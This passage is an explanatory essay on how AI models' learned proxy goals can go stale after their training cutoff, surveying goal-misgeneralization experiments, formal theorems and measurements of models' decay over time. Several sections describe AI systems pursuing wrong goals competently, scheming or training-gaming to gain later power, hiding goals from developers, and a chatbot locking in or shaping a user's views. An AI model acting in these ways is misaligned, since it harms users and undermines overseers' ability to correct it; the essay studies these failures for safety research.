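# Temporal drift after the training cutoff and stale proxy goals in AI models

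## What does it mean for a learned goal to go stale?

Developers train an AI model on data from the past and then deploy it in a world that keeps changing. The model's *training cutoff* is the date after which nothing in the world could enter its training data. *Temporal drift* is change over time in the situations the model meets or in what counts as the right response to them. Drift is familiar as the reason a model's facts go out of date, but it can also make a model's goals go out of date. While developers collect training data, some feature of the world may correlate so closely with what they want that the model learns to pursue the feature instead, and nobody notices because both goals lead to the same behaviour. If the correlation later breaks, an unchanged model can go on competently pursuing the wrong goal. Small laboratory experiments show this mechanism clearly, but there is much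 weaker evidence that the passage of time alone has triggered it in a deployed model.

Suppose a company trains an assistant to keep its users' software secure. Programmers build most software out of packages, which are pieces of code that other people write and maintain, and much of the assistant's work is recommending which ones to use. During training, reviewers check its recommendations and reward the secure ones. Nearly all of the secure packages happen to have a good reputation (many downloads, a long history, praise on programming forums). The assistant learns to recommend the packages that were reputable in its training data, and it passes every test. Some years later, the volunteers who maintained a few of these packages have stopped fixing security holes, and attackers have taken over others and added malicious code. The assistant still recommends these packages and gives correct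 instructions for installing them.

The *intended goal* is what the developers wanted the model to pursue, which here is secure software. Reputation is a *proxy feature* because it correlated with success in training but wasn't what the developers wanted. If the assistant pursues reputation instead of security, it has a *proxy goal*. If the company keeps the assistant in use but has stopped updating its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the assistant is a *frozen model*.

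Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list some conditions that make training more likely to produce a proxy goal. The proxy may be simpler than the true objective, appear more often during training, or be easy to predict when the true objective is hard to predict. Reputation fits this description well as a proxy for secure code, since a package's download count is on its web page, while establishing that the code is secure can take an expert audit. The paper also suggests that when the true objective is hard to predict, a larger model may be less prone to learning a proxy because it has the capacity to represent the true objective.

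Koch and colleagues say that a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. This deliberately minimal definition does not imply that the assistant wants anything, and it is enough for most of what follows.

### Belief, proxy and target

One bad recommendation from the assistant could have three different causes.

- A *stale belief* was true at the cutoff and is now false. The assistant does aim at security, but it relies on the fact that an active team maintains a certain package, and the team has since dissolved.
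- A *stale proxy* is a proxy feature that tracked the intended goal at the cutoff and no longer does. The assistant aims at reputable packages, and reputation has stopped being a good guide to security.
- A *stale target* is a goal that the model learned correctly as it stood at the cutoff, where what people rightly want has since changed. Suppose that "secure" used to mean free of known holes, and that customers now also expect, with good reason, to be able to trace where every package came from. The assistant learned the old standard faithfully. The standard moved.

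A user who sees only the bad recommendation cannot tell whether it comes from a stale belief, a proxy goal or a stale target, but supplying the missing information can help distinguish them. Telling the assistant that the team has dissolved should correct a stale belief. An assistant with a proxy goal could accept the same news, repeat it accurately when asked, and still recommend the package, though whether real models do this is an empirical question. If the target is stale, news about packages won't help, because the assistant would need to learn of the new standard and adopt it.

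*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical case similar to a stale proxy goal. A scheduling assistant that learned its job before the COVID-19 pandemic keeps booking restaurants for its user, Alice, even if it knows that she now prefers video calls. If it did not know this, a stale belief about Alice could explain the bookings equally well.

### A wrong goal is different from a lost ability

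*Goal misgeneralization* is the general name for when a model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, contrast it with capability misgeneralization, in which the model acts incompetently outside the conditions of its training. If the software assistant wrote code that did not run because the programming language had changed, that would be capability misgeneralization, whereas writing working code that installs a compromised package would be goal misgeneralization.

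The distinction matters partly because the two call for different repairs. Ngo and colleagues note that a system that plans with a biased measure of success can get worse as its understanding of the world improves, because it pursues the wrong goal more effectively. Koch and colleagues add that incompetence can cause accidents, whereas a capable system with a wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Their argument is fair for the worst case but weaker for the typical one, since an incompetent system that controls brakes can also kill people.

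The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires that the model still be capable of the intended task. An assistant with no access to events after its training cutoff cannot find out that attackers took over a package last month, so it arguably can no longer do the intended task, and its failure looks more like ignorance than a wrong goal. The clearest cases of a stale goal are those in which the model has access to the new facts, through a search tool or a warning in the user's message, and still acts on the old proxy.

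One published experiment looks much like the compromised package. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert moved through the same space and visited the spheres correctly, so following it brought reward. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and kept losing reward, even though it could observe the losses.

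Shah and colleagues found a milder case in Gopher, a language model. They gave it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the user supplied their values in reply to the model's questions. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still output a question first, such as "What's 6?". So the failure is not limited to game-playing agents or to training by reward.

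In simple settings one can even calculate the difference between a wrong goal and a lost ability. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues took paths across a 20-by-20 grid and asked which of two explanations fitted each path better. An "agent" heads for some square on the grid. A "device" only reacts, by a fixed rule, to whatever lies directly in front of it. If both explanations start out equally likely, the probability that an agent produced path τ is

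P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)),

where p_agt and p_dev are the probabilities of the path under each explanation. Paths that made for the goal's old position after the goal had moved scored 0.9999. Paths that wandered at random scored 0.0674. Paths that reached the goal in its new position also scored 0.9999, so the calculation separates purposeful behaviour from flailing, and one still has to look at where the path leads to know whether the purpose was the right one. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, and they concede that the method quickly becomes unworkable in large environments.

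Goal misgeneralization also differs from *goal misspecification*, in which the developers train on the wrong objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a model can learn the wrong goal even from a perfectly specified objective, and that both problems can occur together. Koch and colleagues distinguish them by how the model scores on its training reward. A model that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on it, while a model with a misgeneralized goal scores badly. For the software assistant, the test would be to show the original reviewers a compromised package along with the current facts. If they would reject it, the reward was sound and the assistant learned something else. If they would approve it because it has a million downloads, the reward was faulty from the start. A stale target fits neither label, since the reviewers were right at the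 time and the assistant learned what they taught.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps using reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The coin was at the far right of every level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

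The researchers then generated new levels with the coin at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin. Sometimes it ran into the coin by accident, but often it missed it and carried on past enemies and obstacles to the right-hand end of the level. A DeepMind replication produced the same behaviour, and the recordings on its page *coinrun videos* show an agent that dodges monsters perfectly well until the episode times out with zero reward. The agent was still skilled at moving through the levels, but it had learned to use that skill to reach the end of the level, which in training was the same thing as reaching the coin.

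Koch and colleagues tested how much variety in training would have prevented this failure. They trained a series of agents with the coin at a random position in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent of the levels, then tested all of them with the coin at a random position in every level. To distinguish lost ability from a wrong goal, they counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin and went on to the end. The wrong-goal failures became rarer as the share of randomized levels rose, and randomizing just 2 percent of levels improved the results greatly. DeepMind's replication instead placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the resulting agent went for the coin wherever the testers put it.

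These altered levels are *distinguishing situations*, in which pursuing the proxy goal can give a clearly worse result by the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has since formally analyzed what happens when such situations are very rare in training but make up most of what the model meets in use. It is encouraging that so few of them sufficed in CoinRun, but somebody had to know which two things might stop occurring together, and that is harder with temporal drift. The makers of the software assistant could train it on past cases of reputable packages that turned out to be compromised, and a small number might be enough. If a proxy had not failed before the cutoff, they would have no past cases to train on.

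A further test complicates the description "go to the end of the level". The CoinRun agent consisted of an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, even though the critic rated the spot just before the wall most highly. The actor had therefore learned something like "move right" and the critic something like "get to the wall", rather than "get the coin".

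It can be just as hard to tell which proxy the software assistant has learned, because "recommend the names that were reputable in the training data" and "recommend whatever has a high reputation now" would have produced the same answers before the cutoff. The fixed list gets worse as its entries age, while current reputation misleads only where public opinion lags behind the state of the code. A developer who guessed the wrong proxy would therefore look for the wrong failures.

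The CoinRun result dates from 2021 and comes from a small network in an arcade game. The researchers moved the coin in a single step between training and testing, so the experiment does not model the passage of time. They mention a factory controller whose observations drift slowly as its surroundings change, as an example of the wider problem, but they did not build one. Another of their experiments is a little closer to ordinary change in the world. The agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were useless. The test introduced no new kind of object, only a change from scarce keys to plentiful ones, and changes in scarcity are common in the world.

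### Where a stale goal belongs among kinds of misalignment

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) classifies the models that training might produce by what they aim at. *Training saints* pursue the *specified goal*, which is roughly what training rewards. *Training-gamers* understand the training process and try to do well in it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. Those that do so to gain power later are *schemers*. The remaining models, *misgeneralized non-training-gamers*, pursue a proxy goal without aiming to do well in training.

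Carlsmith illustrates this last class with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins. Coins are the only gold objects in its training environment, so it learns to collect gold things. Where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, it collects the cupcakes, while a model that had learned to collect coins would continue to do so. If the cupcakes appear a few years after training, rather than in a different test environment, the example describes a stale proxy.

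The software assistant belongs in the same class, and it can fail without scheming. Carlsmith gives three prerequisites for scheming: the model must understand that it is a model in training and what the training rewards, it must care about what happens after the training episode (the period over which training pushes it to do well), and it must conclude that good behaviour now will bring power later. The assistant meets none of them. It performed well in training because reputable packages were secure then. It hides nothing, and it would openly fail a test that used a compromised package. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a capable, goal-directed model that is aware of its situation and was trained with baseline methods. Stale goals can be a serious concern even if that figure is far too high, because they don't require scheming.

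Goal misgeneralization could give a model a motive to deceive. Shah and colleagues point out that a model with an undesired goal would behave in training exactly like the intended model if it were also smart enough to know that developers would penalize it for showing that goal. But deception requires more than a misgeneralized goal, and Carlsmith likewise says that goal misgeneralization does not on its own amount to scheming.

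Training-gamers can also go stale. Carlsmith considers a model that learns in 2023 to do whatever the 2023 reward process would score most highly, and still does so in 2024. He thinks this is less likely than a model that optimizes for whatever reward process is currently in use, because further training in 2024 would correct a model still optimizing for the 2023 process. This argument doesn't apply to a frozen model, which gets no further training.

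## How does a change in the world separate a proxy from the intended goal?

The software assistant went wrong because reputation and security were correlated in its training data but later were not. Many changes in the world could break such a correlation. Statisticians classify these changes by which part of a probability distribution has shifted, and their categories help explain why some kinds of drift produce stale beliefs while others expose a proxy goal or leave a model with a stale target.

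### Changes in the mix of situations and changes in the right response

Let X be what the assistant can see about a package (its name, download count and history) and let Y be the correct verdict, safe or unsafe. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of each combination, and it factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines three kinds of drift by the factor that changes.

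- In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Users ask about different packages, but the correct verdict on each is what it was.
- In *label shift*, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Unsafe packages become more common, but an unsafe package looks just as it always did.
- In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. A package that looks the same as before now deserves a different verdict.

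Covariate shift and label shift change the mix of situations, whereas concept drift changes the right response to the same situation. Concept drift may be the hardest of the three to adapt to, because it changes P(Y | X), which is what a classifier learns to estimate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same categories to large general-purpose models.

Any of these changes can come from new facts, technology, institutions or norms. Here are some hypothetical examples for the software assistant.

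| Source of the change | The mix of situations changes | The right response to the same request changes |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | News of an attack brings a rush of questions about one package | Attackers take over a package that was safe to recommend |
| Technology | Users start asking about packages that AI tools wrote | Faster computers can break an encryption method that used to be sound |
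| Institutions | A package registry starts checking identities, so malicious packages become rarer | A regulator forbids a component that it used to allow |
| Norms | More customers ask for packages that collect no personal data | Customers come to expect that they can trace where a package came from |

Real data rarely change in only one way. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013, from which a model has to tell each student's sex. Photographers took the portraits in much the same way throughout, but hairstyles and clothing changed a great deal. That changes the mix of inputs and presumably also what a given haircut indicates about sex. In a second dataset, of scientific papers, both the terminology and the balance of subjects changed.

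The web text that developers use to train language models also drifts. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text over large web datasets. Its estimates of how much text was AI-written stayed flat until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, then rose sharply. Other changes began long before that, so AI writing can't explain all of the drift. In 2017 Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages, caused one of the sharpest changes by widening its coverage, which doubled the number of distinct sites in one dataset and tripled it in two others. A change in how a dataset is collected can therefore make it drift, even if the world it describes has barely changed.

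Facts and vocabulary can also drift separately. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) distinguishes changes in what words mean from changes in the facts, which it calls "universe shift". After a universe shift, a search system can return documents that were accurate when written but no longer apply.

Whether a change counts as concept drift depends on what the model can see. Suppose that s is a fact the assistant can't see, such as whether anyone still maintains a package. Then

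P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(Y | X, s) P(s | X).

P(Y | X) can change even if P(Y | X, s) never does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 99 percent of maintained packages are safe and 40 percent of abandoned ones are. If volunteers maintain 98 percent of reputable packages, a reputable package is safe with probability 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.40, or about 0.98. If they later maintain only 70 percent, the probability falls to about 0.81. An assistant that sees only reputation faces concept drift. If it can also look up whether anyone maintains the package, it faces a covariate shift instead, because abandoned packages have become more common but the right verdict on each kind is unchanged.

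In these terms, a stale belief is a missing value of s, which a search tool could supply. A proxy goal can persist even with the search tool, because the assistant saw too few abandoned packages in training to learn the correct rule for them. A stale target is a case of concept drift, and more facts about packages cannot correct it.

A change in the mix of situations is enough to separate a proxy from the intended goal. In CoinRun, for example, researchers moved the coin but did not change the reward for reaching it.

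### A formal account of how proxies fail

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, makes this precise. It divides an environment into *levels*. A level θ is one fully specified version of that environment, such as a particular maze. For the software assistant, we can think of a level as one user's request and the true state of every package at that moment.

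A *policy* π is a complete rule for choosing actions. R is the true goal, which corresponds to the intended goal, and R̃ is the proxy goal. The *return* V_R(π; θ) is the expected total reward under R when policy π is used in level θ, with later rewards counting somewhat less. For the theorem below, both goals are scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

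argmax_π V_R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_R(π; θ)

When the most reputable package is also the most secure, the request is non-distinguishing, meaning that pursuing reputation and pursuing security lead to the same choice. Training on such requests never penalizes an assistant that perfectly pursues reputation.

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. For example, if two packages are equally reputable and attackers have taken over one of them, an assistant that pursues reputation could recommend either. The level counts as distinguishing even if the assistant happens to recommend the safe one. Some levels belong to neither class, because a policy that is optimal for the proxy may lose some true return in them, but never more than C.

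Three more quantities describe the shift from training to deployment.

- α is the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing. The rest are non-distinguishing.
- β is the same share in deployment, and it is larger than α.
- ε is the tolerance of training. No real training process finds the exactly optimal policy, so the researchers assume only that it finds some policy whose average return in training is within ε of the maximum.

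The worrying case is the one where α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. Theorem 1 covers what can happen then. If α ≤ ε, there is at least one policy π for which all of the following hold:

V_R(π; training) ≥ max V_R(training) − ε

V_R̃(π; deployment) = max V_R̃(deployment)

V_R(π; deployment) < max V_R(deployment) − βC

If distinguishing levels make up a share of training no larger than the tolerance, a policy can pass training, pursue the proxy perfectly in deployment, and still fall short of the intended goal there by more than β times C.

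The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and, in each distinguishing level, picks a proxy-optimal option that loses more than C. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average training loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it still loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, but it loses more than C on the distinguishing ones, which make up a share β of all levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

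If the proxy never failed before the cutoff, α is 0 and the theorem holds even when ε is 0. The proxy policy is then exactly optimal on the training data, so training longer or more precisely on the same data wouldn't rule it out.

The theorem also assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so the failure it describes isn't caused by ignorance. It doesn't cover an assistant that has no way of learning that attackers have taken over a package. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat partial information separately in an appendix.

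### Possible does not mean likely

Theorem 1 proves that a bad policy exists within the tolerance, but it does not give the probability that training will produce it. A policy that pursues the true goal perfectly is also within the tolerance, and many others may be too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize only the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model *inductive bias*, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that do about equally well on the training data.

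*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a similar situation, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. In one of its examples, an agent learns to predict whether code is correct and then encounters adversarial code. Here too, we cannot infer from the ambiguity alone which goal training will produce.

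*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the CoinRun paper, lists two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the model to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterward. The researchers consider both conditions necessary but not sufficient, even together. Because almost any realistic task meets both conditions, they expect the outcome to depend mostly on inductive bias. Experiments are needed to determine how likely goal misgeneralization is.

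They also showed a bias of this kind by training an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then testing it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, yet the agent went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line on the way. In another maze, the agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers instead trained it with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner, it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore learn a proxy even when training gives some evidence against it.

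*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to use an agent's training history to predict which object it will pursue in a new environment. The agents learn to pursue one object, or two objects in successive stages of training, and then face a choice between two objects. A reliable way to predict that choice would supply what Theorem 1 lacks. But these are small agents choosing between symbols, and predicting whether a language model has learned to value reputation or security would be much harder.

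### The software assistant over several years

The theorem compares one training distribution with one deployment distribution and does not involve time, but we can infer from its proof how to add time. The policy in the proof depends on the levels and the two goals, but not on the mix of levels in deployment. A single frozen policy therefore satisfies the theorem for every β above α, and we can follow it as β rises.

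Suppose the most reputable package was insecure in 0.5 percent of the training requests, so α = 0.005. Let the tolerance ε be 0.01, and let a bad recommendation lose more than C = 0.8 on the scale from 0 to 1. These numbers and the dates below are invented.

| Period | Share of distinguishing requests | Shortfall by the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Training | α = 0.005 | at most 0.005 |
| First year of use | β = 0.02 | more than 0.016 |
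| Third year | β = 0.2 | more than 0.16 |
| Sixth year | β = 0.6 | more than 0.48 |

The assistant passes training with a shortfall of half the tolerance. By the sixth year it loses nearly half of the maximum return, although neither its weights nor the definition of secure software has changed. The shortfall also can't exceed β, because the loss on any single request is at most 1, so in the sixth year it lies between 0.48 and 0.6.

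A conventional test at launch might well miss the problem. If testers draw 200 requests from the same mix as the training data, they should expect one distinguishing request, and there is about a 37 percent chance (0.995²⁰⁰) that they draw none. A sample of 200 requests from the first year of use would have about a 98 percent chance of containing at least one, but someone would still have to check whether the recommended packages were secure. A company that monitored only the packages' popularity would see nothing wrong, because the assistant performs perfectly by the standard of reputation in all six years.

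The example describes a bad case because the policy in the proof takes the harmful option whenever the proxy leaves it a choice. An assistant that chose at random between equally reputable packages would do less damage. The theorem also doesn't require β to rise. If registries removed compromised packages quickly, β could fall and the proxy would become reliable again.

The condition α ≤ ε is also sufficient but not necessary, because its derivation assumes that a bad recommendation could incur the full loss of 1 in training. If the loss were 0.85, the proxy policy would pass with α as high as about 0.0118. A developer who made distinguishing requests slightly more common than the tolerance therefore couldn't conclude that the proxy was gone.

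### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

Factories show both gradual and sudden change. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) concerns models that use sensor readings to predict measurements of silicon wafers. As equipment ages, the readings gradually drift away from those in the training data, and the models steadily lose accuracy. When engineers adjust the process or carry out maintenance, the readings can jump, and the models may fail abruptly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate both kinds of change in norms, using small random steps and occasional large shocks.

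In the formal account only the current value of β matters, but how it reached that value greatly affects how easy the change is to notice. Suppose β rises evenly from 0.02 to 0.6 over three years and a bad recommendation lowers the security score by just over 0.8. The shortfall then grows by about 0.013 a month. An alarm that goes off when the score falls by 0.05 within a month would stay silent for all three years, although the total loss would approach one half. An alarm with the same threshold that compared each month's score with the score at launch would go off in the fourth month. If β instead made the same rise in a week, because attackers had compromised a registry on which most packages depend, either alarm would go off at once, but users would already have installed the packages.

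A sudden break also gives a model less to learn from than a gradual one. When a proxy decays over years, it fails occasionally along the way, and if the decay begins before the training cutoff, some of those failures will be in the training data and raise α. But if a proxy works perfectly until the day it breaks, α is 0 for every model trained before that day. This is again an inference from the definitions, and it suggests that the features with the fewest failures in the training data are not necessarily the safest to rely on.

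Thomas and colleagues found that, across many models and tests, old evaluation results became gradually worse guides to current performance and did not fail at any particular age. We would expect roughly this pattern when many separate changes are averaged together, even if some individual proxies failed suddenly.

### When the intended goal itself changes

Theorem 1 holds the true goal R fixed and changes only the mix of levels, so it covers stale proxies but not stale targets.

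Suppose the assistant learned the old security standard, R₀, exactly, and customers then adopt a new one, R₁, that also requires packages to be traceable. If the assistant's choice falls short by 0.8 under R₁ in 30 percent of requests and by nothing in the rest, its average shortfall is 0.24. More accurate training on the same rewards would not have reduced this shortfall.

The definitions in the formal account allow the old goal to be treated as a proxy for the new one, with the distinguishing levels being those in which the best package by the old standard fails the new one. But the condition α ≤ ε is irrelevant here. It assumes that training penalizes the proxy in distinguishing levels, so that the proxy survives only if those levels are rare. Reviewers who apply R₀ never penalize an assistant for pursuing R₀. Even if half of the training requests had involved untraceable packages, the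 assistant would have received full marks. Using the old goal as the proxy also violates Abdel Sadek and colleagues' explicit assumption that a reliable reward for the true goal is available in distinguishing levels, because nobody could have supplied rewards for a standard that did not yet exist.

Describing a changing goal requires a formalism in which the reward function can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes the *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which assigns a separate reward function to each state of mind a person may be in. A state of mind includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions, and it can change, partly because of what the AI system does.

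A natural way to train a system is to learn what a person wants at the start and then optimize for it. The closest match in the new formalism is to score every later moment by the initial reward function. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. If Charlie endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. This would be worse than being out of date, because the chatbot could also keep Charlie from changing. They call the general result "reward lock-in".

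Carroll and colleagues argue that telling a model about a person's current state of mind, as one more fact about the environment, doesn't settle which reward function should count. In their example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe in them. Afterwards, he wants it always to show them. No policy is optimal by both standards, even if the system knows whether Bob has changed. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible definitions of alignment for such cases and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

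When a goal seems to change, people may only be learning more about deeper preferences that have stayed the same. On this view, customers always wanted software they could trust, and they have discovered that trust requires knowing where a package came from. The old standard would then have been incomplete from the start, and the assistant's problem would be a faulty reward that nobody had noticed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that some apparent changes are like this, and that developers could then treat the underlying preferences as the target. But preferences can also change through drift, deliberate choice or personal transformation, and in those cases there may be no fixed underlying preference to discover.

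The objection seems right about many technical standards but less convincing about social norms. It has limited practical importance for a frozen model, because the model learned from judgments the customers no longer endorse, whether they changed their minds or came to understand their own views better.

### How time differs from other kinds of shift

Models also fail when developers move them to a new hospital, country or group of users. In these cases, the developers can usually collect data from the new setting. Thomas and colleagues recall an early handwriting recognition competition in which census workers had written the training examples and high-school students had written the official test. Systems with an error rate below 1 percent on the census workers' handwriting did substantially worse on the students'. Yann LeCun later fixed the problem by including handwriting from both groups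 in both the training set and the test set, which became the MNIST dataset.

No such repair is possible across time, because nobody can collect examples from next year. Thomas and colleagues point out that developers must estimate future performance from past data alone, and they find that this is also the harder direction. They trained a separate small language model on each year's web text and tested it on the text of every other year. As a measure they used the excess loss

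ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the error on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for the fact that some years are harder to predict than others. The excess loss was greater when a model trained on an earlier year faced a later one than in the reverse direction. The experiment concerns predicting text, and whether goals show the same asymmetry is an open question.

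Developers have two substitutes for a test set from the future. They can treat a date several years ago as the training cutoff and test the model on what followed, a method Thomas and colleagues borrow from finance. They can also invent possible futures, as the CoinRun researchers did when they created levels with the coin in new places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rely on something like this when they assume that developers can train on distinguishing levels after identifying them. They acknowledge that other assumptions may be necessary if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. Neither substitute can reveal a failure that has not yet happened and that nobody has imagined.

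Another difference is that all copies of a model become outdated together. This is an inference from the copies' shared weights and training cutoff, not an experimental finding. Suppose a thousand companies use the software assistant. If the proxy fails in only one country, the companies there will get worse results than the others, and the comparison may reveal the problem. If it fails because time has passed, β rises for all of them, so the errors coincide and there is no up-to-date copy of the model to compare against. Asking a second copy to check the first would help little, since it would have learned to value reputation from the same data.

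The copies may fail at different rates because some companies work in programming languages whose packages change slowly, and some give their copy a search tool or instructions that mention recent attacks. A newer model could also serve as a comparison if its training data include cases where the old proxy failed. If the proxy only began to fail after the newer model's cutoff, the two models might agree and both be wrong.

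## How much worse do models get on data from after their training, and which features fail first?

Researchers measure how quickly a model goes out of date by training it on data up to some date and testing it on later data. A lower score on the later data isn't enough to show that the model is out of date, because that data may be harder for any model. In more careful studies, researchers therefore also train a *control*, a second model of the same kind whose training data includes the later period but not the test items. The gap between the two models' scores on the same test shows how much worse the first model does because it is out of date.

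Almost all of this work measures either accuracy or how well a model predicts text. We can use these measurements to learn how fast learned patterns stop holding and which fail first, as we would want to know for a proxy feature. A decline doesn't by itself show that a model has a wrong goal, since a model that merely lacks recent facts would also score worse.

### Predicting the text of 2018 and 2019

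Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) ran an early and careful version of this experiment in *Mind the Gap*. They used two collections of news articles and one of scientific abstracts, and tested on documents from 2018 and 2019. They trained an out-of-date model on documents published up to September 2017, and a control model on the same amount of text from the most recent end of each collection. Both language models had 287 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

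They measured *perplexity*,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)),

where N is the number of words in the test text and p is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. A perplexity of 22 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Test text | Control | Out-of-date model | Increase | Share of the control's training data from 2018–2019 |
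|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, from 2007 on | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| News, larger collection from 1969 on | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The 16 percent figure depends on how up to date the control is as well as on how stale the other model is, so it is not a general rate of decay. In that collection, over a third of the control's training data came from the test period, and Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger gap to this.

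When the researchers compared the models month by month within the two years, the gap between them widened on all three collections. It also widened in five other test periods, and in German, where the out-of-date model was 15.2 percent worse overall. To measure the effect over longer periods, they trained eleven models on equal amounts of text, with each training period ending six months earlier than the last, back to September 2012. Perplexity on the 2018–2019 documents kept rising as the time between the training and test data grew to more than five years.

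A larger model did not get worse more slowly. The researchers trained an out-of-date model with 448 million parameters, about 60 percent more than the first. Its perplexity was 5.5 percent lower, but it got worse over time at about the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller, up-to-date control outperformed it. Both out-of-date models were small, so the comparison doesn't rule out that a thousandfold increase in size would change that rate, but it is evidence against assuming that scale alone will solve the problem.

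### Names, numbers and new words

Lazaridou and colleagues then broke the decline down by kind of word. Common nouns accounted for most of the overall decline because there are so many of them, but performance fell fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The model did badly on political figures whose position changed during the test period, such as Bolsonaro and Pompeo, and on terms tied to changing public attitudes, such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". Performance also fell faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

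The out-of-date model did worst on words that had been rare or absent before the cutoff. The researchers found 287 such words in the news collection, mentioned 87,636 times in the test documents. The model's perplexity on them was about 110, compared with 22 on all words. On a word's first mention in a document, it was about 695. On the second mention, it fell to 76 if the first was still within the text the model could take into account, but was over 2,700 if the first was too far back.

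So a model with fixed weights can use a new word that appears in its input. Two question-answering tests fit this pattern. Models asked from memory who held a government post in 2019 did much worse the earlier their training data ended. But when researchers supplied a 2009 news article and asked a question about it, a model trained to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained to the end of 2009 (0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1). A document in the prompt can therefore correct a stale belief. The second test asked models to copy an answer from a passage, so it is weak evidence about whether a model would act on new information that conflicted with a learned preference.

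An overall score can also hide most of the damage. When the researchers let the out-of-date model keep updating its weights on each new article, perplexity on the new words fell by 40 percent, but overall perplexity fell by only about 1 percent.

### Decay within months, and an average over many tasks

Models also get worse on newer tweets, over shorter periods. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, trained a language model on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every three months with 4.2 million more. They tested every version on tweets from each quarter of 2020 and 2021, using a measure similar to perplexity, except that the model predicts each word from the words on both sides. The version from the first quarter of 2020 was 7.5 percent worse on tweets from a year later and 13.7 percent worse on tweets from the end of 2021. The other versions got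 about 8 to 11 percent worse over a year.

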